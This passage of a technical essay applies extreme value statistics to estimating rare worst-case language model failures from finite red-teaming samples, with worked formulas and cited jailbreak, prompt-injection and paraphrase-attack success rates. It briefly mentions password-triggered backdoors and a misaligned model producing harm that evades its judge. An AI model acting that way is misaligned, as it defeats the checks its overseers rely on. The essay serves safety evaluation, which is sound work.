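# Estimating worst-case model behavior from finite red-teaming samples with extreme value statistics

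## What a finite red-teaming sample can say about the worst case

Red teaming means testing a language model, usually before release, with prompts meant to draw out harmful or unwanted behavior. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and with values that exceed a high threshold. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Red teamers also have to extrapolate from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate roughly, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, that an evaluation set typically holds hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed language models process billions a day. A behavior that appears once in ten million prompts will almost certainly be absent from the test, but will occur about a hundred times in every billion prompts. This section covers how far the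 worst test results can be used to estimate the worst results in use.

### Where the data come from

A query is one input to the model. The model samples its output at random, so the same query can get a refusal ninety-nine times and harmful instructions the hundredth time. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, then decides whether the output shows the unwanted behavior, or how severe it is. Below, m is the number of queries tested and n is the number expected in deployment.

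People wrote the early large collections of attacks by hand. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly, which produced 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The team also used the pairwise choices to train a model that gives any reply a continuous harmlessness score.

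In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the offensive answers. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, a rate of 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies. The rate rose above 40%, and 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. The chatbot was the same in both runs. A failure rate therefore depends on the source of the questions (and the judge) as well as the model, and it can change tenfold when only the source changes.

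Developers in 2026 still publish mostly rates of this kind. OpenAI gives one refusal rate per model for cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives more detail. The model responded harmlessly to single harmful requests 94.67% of the time through the bare programming interface and 99.53% in the consumer app, where standing instructions add safety guidance.

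A single success rate is not enough when an attacker can try again, so the card also gives success rates after k attempts. On a benchmark of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads while it works), the attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For coding tasks, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. An automated attacker with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. A stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same scenarios and at least once in 38 of them. In both runs a safety classifier sent most requests to an older model, so the figures describe the deployed system rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

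Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack under only one or a few of its possible settings. They ran an attack called PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until another complies, on 100 harmful prompts against the small open model Mistral-7B. The best of three attack templates succeeded on 69% of the prompts, but for 88% of the prompts, at least one of the three succeeded.

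### Five meanings of "worst case"

None of these figures is a worst case, a term people use to mean at least five different things. Three of these meanings, all defined by Jones and colleagues, depend on the elicitation probability p, the probability that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the unwanted behavior.

Take three queries with elicitation probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.4. The *worst-query risk* is the highest of these, 0.4. The *behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability passes a chosen threshold; with the threshold at 0.1, it is one in three. The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behavior:

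1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the example that is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.6, or about 41%.

With three queries, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are nearly the same, but with many queries they can differ greatly. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is negligible and the behavior frequency is zero at any useful threshold, yet the aggregate risk is about 63%. In experiments on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues also found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. The worst-query risk is the relevant number for a developer who fears a jailbreak that works every time and that users will share, while the aggregate risk is relevant if even one leaked recipe would be a disaster.

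The *most severe output among n* is the highest severity score among the outputs of n queries, where the score measures how bad an output is on a numerical scale. A model that is rude to one user in a hundred may have a far higher failure rate than a model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent once in a million conversations, but few people would call the first model more dangerous.

Finally, some people mean the *worst possible output* on any input. A sample of queries is evidence about the other four quantities because they are defined by the source of those queries, but the worst possible output doesn't depend on any source, so it isn't a statistical question. Taken literally, it is also uninteresting, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every string some probability, however tiny, and its worst possible output is therefore the worst text anyone could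 write. A more useful version asks for the worst behavior a determined adversary could find, which calls for search or proof. As Jones and colleagues note, an optimizer can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and it can miss real ones because it searched the wrong kind of input or stopped too early.

### What counting alone gives

Suppose a red team runs m = 1,000 queries, independent draws from the same source as the deployment queries, and the judge finds no failure. Let q be the true failure rate, meaning the probability that a random query, answered once, shows the behavior. The probability of a clean test is then (1 − q)ᵐ. Values of q that make this less than 5% are hard to reconcile with what happened. The borderline value solves

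(1 − q)ᵐ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m,

where the approximation uses ln(1 − q) ≈ −q for small q. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean queries it gives an upper bound of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Over a million deployment queries, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures, though the true number may be zero. The clean test therefore rules out almost no value of the aggregate risk, which is zero at q = 0 and practically one at q = 0.3%. More testing lowers the bound only in proportion to the number of test queries. To bound the expected number of failures below one in a deployment of n queries, a team needs about 3n test queries without a failure.

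Real tests don't fully meet the rule's conditions, mostly in ways that loosen the bound. In one set of browser tests, Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts counted as independent, the bound would be 0.27%. But ten attempts at one scenario contain little information about other scenarios. The sample size is only 110, and the bound 2.7%, for the share of new scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Even that bound treats the scenarios as random draws, although the testers chose them. The human data have a similar weakness. About 80% of the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected came from about 50 workers, so there are far fewer independent ideas than attacks.

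Judges also make mistakes. If a judge misses one failure in five, the bound rises from 3/m to 3/(0.8m), which is 0.375% for 1,000 queries. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, used a panel of three judge models to re-examine every apparent success and decide by majority vote. This removes false alarms but does not recover failures that the initial scoring missed, which are the more serious error when bounding rare harm. Perez and colleagues treat a clean result as evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases tested.

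Counting can do a little more when each query has a score and not just a pass or a fail. The score might be the query's elicitation probability or the severity of the output. How likely is it that deployment will beat the highest score of the test? If all m + n scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties do not occur, and the highest score is equally likely to fall at any of the m + n positions. Deployment holds n of them. The probability of a new record is therefore

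n/(n + m),

which is 99.9% for m = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000. Even a deployment no larger than the test beats the record half the time.

The condition about ties matters in practice because, on a rating scale from 0 to 4, no later output can score higher than the first 4, however much worse it is. Studying records therefore requires a finer score, such as the continuous harmlessness score.

The formula holds for every continuous distribution, so it can't be used to predict the size of the new record. Counting can estimate how many queries will exceed the old record. On average, a share 1/(m + 1) of the distribution lies above the highest of m draws, or about 999 queries in a million, and the rule of three again gives an upper bound of 3,000. But suppose the highest elicitation probability in the test was 0.01. The 999 queries might all lie between 0.01 and 0.011, or a few of them might reach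 0.9. Counting can't distinguish these cases because it uses only ranks, which are the same in both.

Anthropic takes a similar view of its own alignment tests. It writes that some behaviors are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well, and it regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluation. This seems right for methods that only count failures.

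### The assumption that extreme value methods add

One way past this limit is to use the near misses. In a pass/fail record, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.2 that happened to get a refusal looks the same as one with a probability of one in a billion. Scores preserve the difference. Suppose that of 1,000 test queries, 100 score above 1, ten above 2 and one above 3, so that each further unit of score cuts the number tenfold. If this pattern continues beyond the data, one query in a million scores above 6, and 6 is roughly the score to expect from the worst query in a deployment of a million. Counting alone would have shown only that the worst deployment query would almost certainly score higher than the worst test query.

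Extrapolating beyond the test scores is reliable only if, above some level, the share of queries exceeding a given score falls along a simple curve, and the highest test scores already lie on that curve. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect such a curve, because the far tail takes one of a few shapes for a wide class of distributions. It does not guarantee that 1,000 queries reach far enough into the tail to reveal that shape.

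The assumption is most plausible when failure is a matter of degree, so that many queries almost work and a few work fully. It breaks down when a failure has a separate cause that produces no near misses. If someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret password, a thousand ordinary queries can produce a smooth set of scores that shows no trace of the password. Like the counting rules, the estimate also requires test and deployment queries to come from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model.

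## The mathematics of maxima, exceedances and return levels

Let F(x) be the probability that a random query scores x or less. The survival function, 1 − F(x), is then the share of queries that score above x. If the scores of n queries are independent draws from this distribution, the highest of them, Mₙ, is at most x only when all n scores are:

Pr(Mₙ ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

The formula is exact, but it doesn't help a red team that has to estimate F from a small test. Suppose one query in a million scores above x, but the team estimates one in ten million. Its estimate of F(x) is off by less than a millionth, but over a million queries it would put the probability that no score exceeds x at 90%, when the true probability is 37%. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, therefore accepts that F is unknown and looks for distributions that approximate Fⁿ directly.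 The central limit theorem similarly gives a roughly normal distribution for the average of many draws, for almost any distribution of the single draws.

### The limit distribution of maxima

As n grows, Mₙ moves up toward the highest possible score, or grows without bound if there is none. Its distribution settles into a stable shape only after a shift and a change of scale, so the theorem concerns (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ, where the constants bₙ and aₙ > 0 may depend on n. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if some choice of constants makes the distribution of this quantity converge, and the limit is not a single point, then the limit is a generalized extreme value distribution (GEV):

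G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)}, for all z with 1 + ξ(z − μ)/s > 0

Here μ is the location, s > 0 the scale and ξ, the tail index, the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula turns into

G(z) = exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/s]}

In practice, an analyst does not need to know aₙ and bₙ, because the μ and s estimated by fitting a GEV to observed maxima absorb these constants. Smith and Weissman recount in *Extreme Values* that Fisher and Tippett first stated the theorem without a rigorous proof, which Gnedenko later supplied.

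A simple argument shows why the limits form such a small family. The highest of 2n scores is the larger of two maxima, each taken over n scores. If G describes the maximum of n scores for large n, then G² describes the maximum of 2n. But 2n is also a large number, so G² must be G again, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The same goes for G³ and every higher power. Statisticians call distributions with this property max-stable, and the GEV distributions are the only ones. The case ξ = 0 is easy to check: the k-th power of exp(−e^(−z)) is exp(−e^(−(z − log k))), the same curve moved to the right by log k. (All logarithms here are natural.)

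The sign of ξ separates three types of limit. Early analysts chose one of them before fitting and then, as Coles objects, carried on as if the choice were certain. With the single formula they estimate ξ, and the uncertainty of the estimate includes the uncertainty about the type. An ordinary distribution leads to each type:

| Type | ξ | Distribution of one score | Rescaled maximum | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
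| Gumbel | 0 | exponential, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x) | Mₙ − log n | exp(−e^(−z)) |
| Fréchet | 1 | Pareto, F(x) = 1 − 1/x for x ≥ 1 | Mₙ/n | exp(−1/z) for z > 0 |
| Weibull | −1 | uniform between 0 and 1 | n(Mₙ − 1) | e^z for z < 0 |

In the exponential case, a single score exceeds log n + z with probability e^(−z)/n. The probability that none of n scores exceeds this level is (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)). The maximum is therefore near log n, and a thousand times as many queries raise it by only 6.9. With Pareto scores, the maximum grows in proportion to n, so a thousand times as many queries raise it about a thousandfold. Uniform scores cannot exceed 1, and the gap between the maximum and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

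Values of ξ as large as 1 or as low as −1 are extreme. Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/ν, so ξ = 0.1 when ν = 10. A beta distribution whose density behaves like (1 − x)^(b−1) near its upper endpoint has ξ = −1/b.

The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but the error in the Gumbel approximation to its maxima shrinks only like 1/log n. Smith and Weissman show that at any finite n, a GEV with a slightly negative ξ can match the distribution of the maximum more closely than the Gumbel limit does. Matching the terms in their expansion gives ξ ≈ −1/bₙ², where bₙ is roughly the level that one draw in n exceeds. This is about −0.10 for the maximum of a thousand draws and −0.04 for the maximum of a million. So even an error-free fit to the maxima of blocks of a thousand normal scores would give a ξ that is too low for extrapolating to a billion.

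### When a limit exists

The theorem leaves open whether a given distribution has a limit. Gnedenko found the exact conditions, which concern only the survival function at high levels. For a Fréchet limit, scores must have no upper end, and the ratio [1 − F(tx)]/[1 − F(t)] must approach x^(−1/ξ) as t grows. Doubling a high level then divides the share of scores above it by about the same factor, whatever the level. For a Weibull limit, scores must have a finite upper end, and close to that end, each halving of the remaining distance must divide the share by about the same factor. The Gumbel condition is looser. It requires a step length ψ(t), which may change with the level t, such that going x steps up from a high t multiplies the share by about e^(−x). The average excess over t, among scores above t, can serve as the step length. A distribution with a Gumbel limit may or may not have an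 upper end, so a bounded score does not by itself imply a negative ξ.

*Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975) describes the condition behind the method as one that all common continuous distributions satisfy, but some other distributions fail it. If the share of scores above x falls only like 1/log x, doubling a high x hardly changes the share, and the tail is too heavy for any ξ. Discrete scores can fail because they move in jumps. For example, if a score counts the heads before the first tail in a series of fair coin tosses, each further head halves the remaining share, however high the count, and no rescaling smooths out these jumps. Whole-number severity ratings from 0 to 4 have no useful limit either.

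### The limit distribution of exceedances

The second limit theorem uses every score above a high threshold, not just the maximum of the n scores. de Haan (1971), in *Weak limits of residual life times*, introduces the problem with a light bulb. If lifetimes are exponential, a bulb that has burned for t hours has the same distribution of remaining life as a new one. For other lifetimes this distribution depends on t, and de Haan asked which distributions it can approach, after rescaling, as t grows. If lifetimes have no upper bound, the only possible limits are the exponential and the Pareto type, and they arise exactly when the maxima of the lifetimes have a Gumbel or a Fréchet limit.

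The general result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, also covers tails with an upper end. Take a threshold u and call the amount by which a score exceeds it the excess. The theorem states that the excesses, suitably rescaled, approach a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) as u rises toward the upper end of the scores, if and only if the maxima have a GEV limit. For a high threshold, the probability that an excess is at most y is then approximately

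H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0 with 1 + ξy/σ > 0

and at ξ = 0 it is the exponential distribution, H(y) = 1 − e^(−y/σ). The scale σ > 0 depends on the threshold. The earlier example, in which the share of queries falls tenfold with every further unit of score, has an exponential tail with σ = 1/log 10, or about 0.43.

The ξ of the excesses is the ξ of the maxima. Coles shows this in a few lines. Suppose the maximum of k scores, for some large k, follows a GEV with parameters μ, s and ξ. Then F(x)ᵏ ≈ G(x), and taking logarithms gives

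k log F(x) ≈ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)

At high levels F(x) is close to 1, so log F(x) ≈ −[1 − F(x)], and therefore

1 − F(x) ≈ (1/k)[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)

The probability that a score exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u, is the value of this expression at u + y divided by its value at u. The factor 1/k cancels, which leaves

{[1 + ξ(u + y − μ)/s] / [1 + ξ(u − μ)/s]}^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), with σ = s + ξ(u − μ)

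This is the survival function of a GPD. The derivation has changed the scale but left the exponent the same. The block size k also no longer appears, so maxima of blocks of 100 and 1,000 scores have the same ξ, provided both block sizes are large enough for the approximation to hold.

If the excesses over u follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, then the excesses over any higher threshold v also follow a GPD, with shape ξ and scale σ + ξ(v − u). Extrapolation relies on this property. An analyst estimates ξ and σ from the observed excesses, and the formula then determines the tail above the data.

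### Block maxima or peaks over threshold

Each theorem has its own way of fitting a tail. The block maxima method applies the GEV to the highest score in each of many equal blocks, while peaks over threshold applies the GPD to all scores above one threshold. With 10,000 scored test queries, the steps might be:

| Step | Block maxima | Peaks over threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split the scores at random into 100 blocks of 100. | Set u at the level that 5% of the scores exceed. |
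| 2 | Keep the highest score of each block. | Keep the 500 scores above u and subtract u from each. |
| 3 | Fit a GEV to the 100 maxima. | Fit a GPD to the 500 excesses. |
| 4 | Raise the fitted G to the power n/100, because n deployment queries make n/100 blocks. | Multiply the fitted survival function by 0.05 to get the share of all queries above a level. |

Keeping only each block's maximum wastes data. If the 100 highest of these 10,000 scores are scattered at random over the 100 blocks, about 37 blocks will contain none of them. The method then discards about 37 of the 100 highest scores, because each shares a block with a higher one, and uses about 37 lower scores from the blocks that have none. Coles prefers thresholds for this reason whenever the full data are available. With either method, the choice of block size or threshold is a judgment call. Small blocks or a low threshold may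 make the limit formula fit badly and bias the result, while large blocks or a high threshold leave few values for estimating ξ.

Statisticians still disagree about how much it matters that the block maxima method discards some large observations. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, report a general consensus that threshold methods use extreme observations more efficiently, but argue that either method can be better depending on the distribution behind the data. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (2013) finds block maxima rather efficient under usual practical conditions, and notes that sometimes only the maxima are available, as in long historical records. For tails with positive ξ, *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025) combines the two approaches by applying a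 threshold method to the largest block maxima.

For red teaming, thresholds seem the natural default, because queries have no obvious block like the year in hydrology and a team normally has the score of every query. The exception is an automated attack that tries each scenario many times and logs only the best attempt. Its log is a list of block maxima, so the GEV is the distribution to fit.

### The return level

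Let ζ be the share of queries that score above the threshold u. A query scores above some higher level x if it passes u and its excess is more than x − u. The share of all queries above x is therefore approximately

1 − F(x) ≈ ζ[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The return level xₙ is the level that, on average, one query in n exceeds, and n is its return period. To find it, set the share equal to 1/n and solve for the level:

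[1 + ξ(xₙ − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) = 1/(nζ)

1 + ξ(xₙ − u)/σ = (nζ)^ξ

xₙ = u + (σ/ξ)[(nζ)^ξ − 1]

The product nζ is the number of deployment queries to expect above the threshold, and it must be greater than 1 for the formula to apply. As ξ goes to zero, [(nζ)^ξ − 1]/ξ tends to log(nζ), so for an exponential tail

xₙ = u + σ log(nζ)

In the example with the tenfold drops, u = 1, ζ = 0.1 and σ = 1/log 10, so the return level for a million queries is 1 + log(100,000)/log 10 = 6, as before.

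At ξ = 0, every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount, 2.3σ. At ξ = −0.1 each tenfold increase adds 21% less than the one before, and at ξ = +0.1 it adds 26% more. Plotted against the logarithm of n, the return level is a straight line in the first case, flattens out in the second and steepens in the third. For any negative ξ, (nζ)^ξ shrinks to zero as n grows, and the return level approaches an upper endpoint,

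u − σ/ξ

which lies above u because ξ is negative. The fitted tail gives no probability at all to scores beyond it.

Hydrologists often use block maxima to define the N-year return level, as the level that a year's highest value exceeds with probability 1/N. For long return periods, this is practically the same as the level that observations exceed an average of 1/N times per year. Under either definition, as Coles cautions, a return period is meaningful only while conditions stay the same. For a language model, those conditions include the model itself and the source of the queries.

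### A worked example

When a judge scores the severity of each output between 0 and 1, the logit of the score p, log[p/(1 − p)], maps this range onto the whole real line, so even a fitted tail with no upper limit can't imply a score above 1. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou (2026) fitted GPDs on this scale to the toxicity scores of four open models, each with 30,000 prompts, using the highest 1% of scores as the tail. The estimates of ξ ranged from −0.18 to just below zero. For the model whose estimate was closest to zero, the 95% interval ran from −0.13 to +0.11, so −0.1, 0 and +0.1 are all compatible with its data.

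Suppose, then, that a team sets its threshold at u = −6, a score of 0.0025, that ζ = 0.05 of its test queries exceed it, and that σ = 0.5. (These three numbers are invented.) The deployment will bring n = 100 million queries, of which nζ = 5 million should pass the threshold. For an exponential tail the return level is

−6 + 0.5 × log(5,000,000) = −6 + 7.71 = 1.71

which corresponds to a score of 0.85. The table gives the return level on the logit scale for several numbers of queries, with the score in brackets.

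| Number of queries n | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −4.38 (0.012) | −4.04 (0.017) | −3.61 (0.026) |
| 10,000 | −3.69 (0.024) | −2.89 (0.053) | −1.69 (0.16) |
| 1 million | −2.69 (0.063) | −0.59 (0.36) | 3.75 (0.98) |
| 100 million | −2.07 (0.11) | 1.71 (0.85) | 12.38 (0.999996) |

At a thousand queries, all three tails predict a worst score of around 0.02. At 100 million, one predicts an output that the judge would rate as fairly harmless, and another predicts an output with nearly the highest possible score. The threshold, the scale and the share above the threshold are the same in every column, so this gap comes entirely from a difference of 0.2 in the tail index, which is smaller than the width of Zhou's interval.

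With ξ = −0.1 the upper endpoint is −6 + 0.5/0.1 = −1, a score of 0.27. This is the highest score the fitted model allows in a deployment of any size, but an estimated endpoint is too unreliable to treat as a hard limit. Coles fitted a GEV to the breaking strengths of 63 glass fibers, with the signs reversed so that the weakest fiber became the maximum. The estimated endpoint corresponded to a physically impossible strength of −1.59, and the 95% interval for ξ, from −0.22 to 0.05, included values with no endpoint. For a red team, underestimating the endpoint is more dangerous than overestimating it.

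### Why a return level is not a maximum

It is tempting to read xₙ as the worst score that n queries will produce. But each query exceeds xₙ with probability 1/n, so the probability that none of n independent queries does is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

and the probability of at least one exceedance is about 63%. The number of exceedances is close to a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The worst of n scores is thus more likely than not to lie above the return level. In the example with ξ = 0, the return level on the logit scale is 1.71, while the median of the maximum is 1.90 and its mean 2.00.

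The return level is sometimes confused with the expected maximum. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) applies return levels to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and describes the return level as the maximum to expect over the coming period. For one password-checking function, the paper measures the difference in computation between two similar inputs. Its exponential model gave a return level of 73 for the next 20,000 iterations, with an interval from 48 to 99, and the largest difference the fuzzer then found was 96. With an exponential tail, the expected maximum is 0.58σ higher than the return level. The paper's return levels rise by 7 when the number of iterations doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, which implies that σ is about 10 and the expected maximum is about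 6 above the return level. Most of the gap between 73 and 96 must therefore have another cause, but treating the return level as the expected maximum still understates the worst case implied by the fitted tail.

The GPD also gives the average amount by which scores above the return level exceed it. For ξ < 1 this is

[σ + ξ(xₙ − u)]/(1 − ξ)

and for ξ ≥ 1 it is infinite. In the example it is 0.5 on the logit scale at ξ = 0, but 2.6 at ξ = +0.1. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use the same calculation to train neural networks that hedge financial positions. Their training target is the average loss in a chosen worst share of outcomes, which they extrapolate from a fitted GPD. The resulting networks behaved much like conventionally trained ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios.

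A developer who wants a level that the whole deployment will probably stay below needs a return period longer than the deployment. For a probability c that at least one of n queries exceeds the level, the return period must be n/[−log(1 − c)], which is 19.5n for c = 5%. For a deployment of 100 million queries, that is about 1.95 billion queries. In the example, using this longer period raises the score from 0.85 to 0.96 if ξ = 0, and from 0.11 to 0.14 if ξ = −0.1.

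## Giving each prompt a score that has a tail

Neither way of fitting a tail works on pass/fail results. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the share of results above any level between 0 and 1 is the failure rate. Above 1 the share is zero, so there are no excesses to fit. Coarse grades, like the ratings from 0 to 4, are hardly better. The judge model that comes with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, gives only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

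A red team can get a finer score by grading how severe each output is, or by keeping the yes/no judgment and estimating each query's elicitation probability.

### Severity or probability

The possible scores differ in what they treat as random:

| Score | Query | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of many answers to one query | fixed | random |
| Severity of the answer when the model always picks the likeliest next word | random | determined by the query |
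| Severity of one sampled answer to each query | random | random |
| Elicitation probability | random | averaged out |

A return level for a million therefore refers to a million answers to the same query in the first row and to a million different queries in the other rows.

A severity score suits behavior that comes in degrees, such as toxicity, but its scale is partly arbitrary. Taking its logarithm keeps the outputs in the same order but changes the tail index. For example, a Pareto tail with ξ = 1 becomes an exponential tail with ξ = 0. An elicitation probability has a fixed meaning, since 0.01 is one answer in a hundred under any judge, but it counts an answer that barely crosses the threshold as much as the worst one imaginable. Both scores usually have a maximum of 1, and many values at or near that limit can distort a tail fit. Forecasts of the riskiest query use the elicitation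 score, −log(−log p), because it removes the limit by mapping probabilities onto the whole real line. It turns 0.001 into −1.9 and 0.99 into 4.6.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, measured the severity tail of a single fixed prompt. They used TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, so they treated hard-to-read text as the unwanted behavior and scored it with a standard readability index. To reach rare outputs, they repeatedly cut a story short, let the model write a new ending, and were more likely to accept it if it moved the score in the direction they wanted. They then reweighted the collected stories to recover the model's original distribution. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, this method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary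 sampling did.

Many of the most extreme stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, which produced enormous words and therefore very poor readability scores. The model gave some of these texts a high probability. A tail fitted to moderately difficult stories would contain little information about this separate cause of extreme scores.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the queries random instead. The target model always picks the most likely next token, so each query has one answer, which they score by length or repetitiveness. Each stage of their search keeps the highest-scoring queries, generates variations that score above the same threshold, and then raises the threshold. If each stage keeps the top tenth, four stages reach a score that only one query in 10,000 exceeds. The queries come from an artificial distribution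 built on another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common the behavior is in deployment.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The most detailed measurements of elicitation probabilities for harmful requests come from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. Each model answered each request once by always picking the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. They counted an answer as harmful if the StrongREJECT judge scored it at least 0.75.

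| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one deterministic answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For nearly three quarters of the queries, Llama-3.1-8B had a small but nonzero elicitation probability that sampling a single answer would almost never reveal. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples per query it gave them to more.

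Angell and colleagues also instructed another model, Grok-3, to paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without turning them into attacks. The rewordings shifted the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst rewording. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates favors overestimates, but ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. When sampled 100 times per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set of original queries and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

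An elicitation probability is therefore a property of a prompt's exact wording, not its topic. A red team that tests one phrasing of each request draws only one sample from a very wide distribution of probabilities, and the phrasing users settle on may have a different probability.

### How the judge's errors enter the tail

Let r be the probability that the judge flags a truly harmful answer, and f the probability that it flags a harmless one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for what the team then measures. In terms of the elicitation probability p, it is

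measured p = r·p + f·(1 − p)

When p is small, false alarms distort its estimate more than missed failures do. A judge that misses half of the failures halves every small probability, which is tolerable if the probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. A judge with a false-alarm rate of f adds about f to every small probability. With f = 0.001, queries with true probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ both appear to have a probability of about 0.001. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured positives false even when the true rate is also 0.1%.

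In the experiment with 10,000 answers per query, if the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, a query that never produced harm would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one flagged answer. Olmo-3-7B's low share of queries with a flagged answer, 17.9%, limits how much of the results such false alarms can explain. If they were equally likely for all queries, a rate above about two in 100,000 would have pushed that share higher. But the other models write different answers, which the judge may misread more often.

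Solving the formula for p gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (measured p − f)/(r − f)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both of the judge's error rates from a small set of answers with human labels, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supplies a confidence interval for the corrected rate. A small set is not enough for rare behavior. If the judge raises no false alarms on 300 harmless answers, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, and that bound is too loose for correcting a probability of one in 10,000.

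The correction also uses one pair of error rates for all queries, whereas a tail fit depends on the few highest scores. Suppose the judge consistently misreads the answers to one harmless query. That query's measured probability will be near 1, making it the sample maximum. People can catch such cases by reading the answers to the top-scoring queries, which takes little time because there are few of them. But if the judge fails to recognize some kind of harm, a query that elicits it will score low, and nobody will read the answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of agents that carry out transactions, argues that developers should use the judge's measured miss rate to correct their reported figures, not just report it alongside them. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that evades the judge.

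With severity scores, the judge's error adds directly to the score. The highest measured score therefore depends partly on which output received the largest error. If the errors have a heavier tail than the true severities, the fitted tail index will be that of the errors.

### Measuring small probabilities

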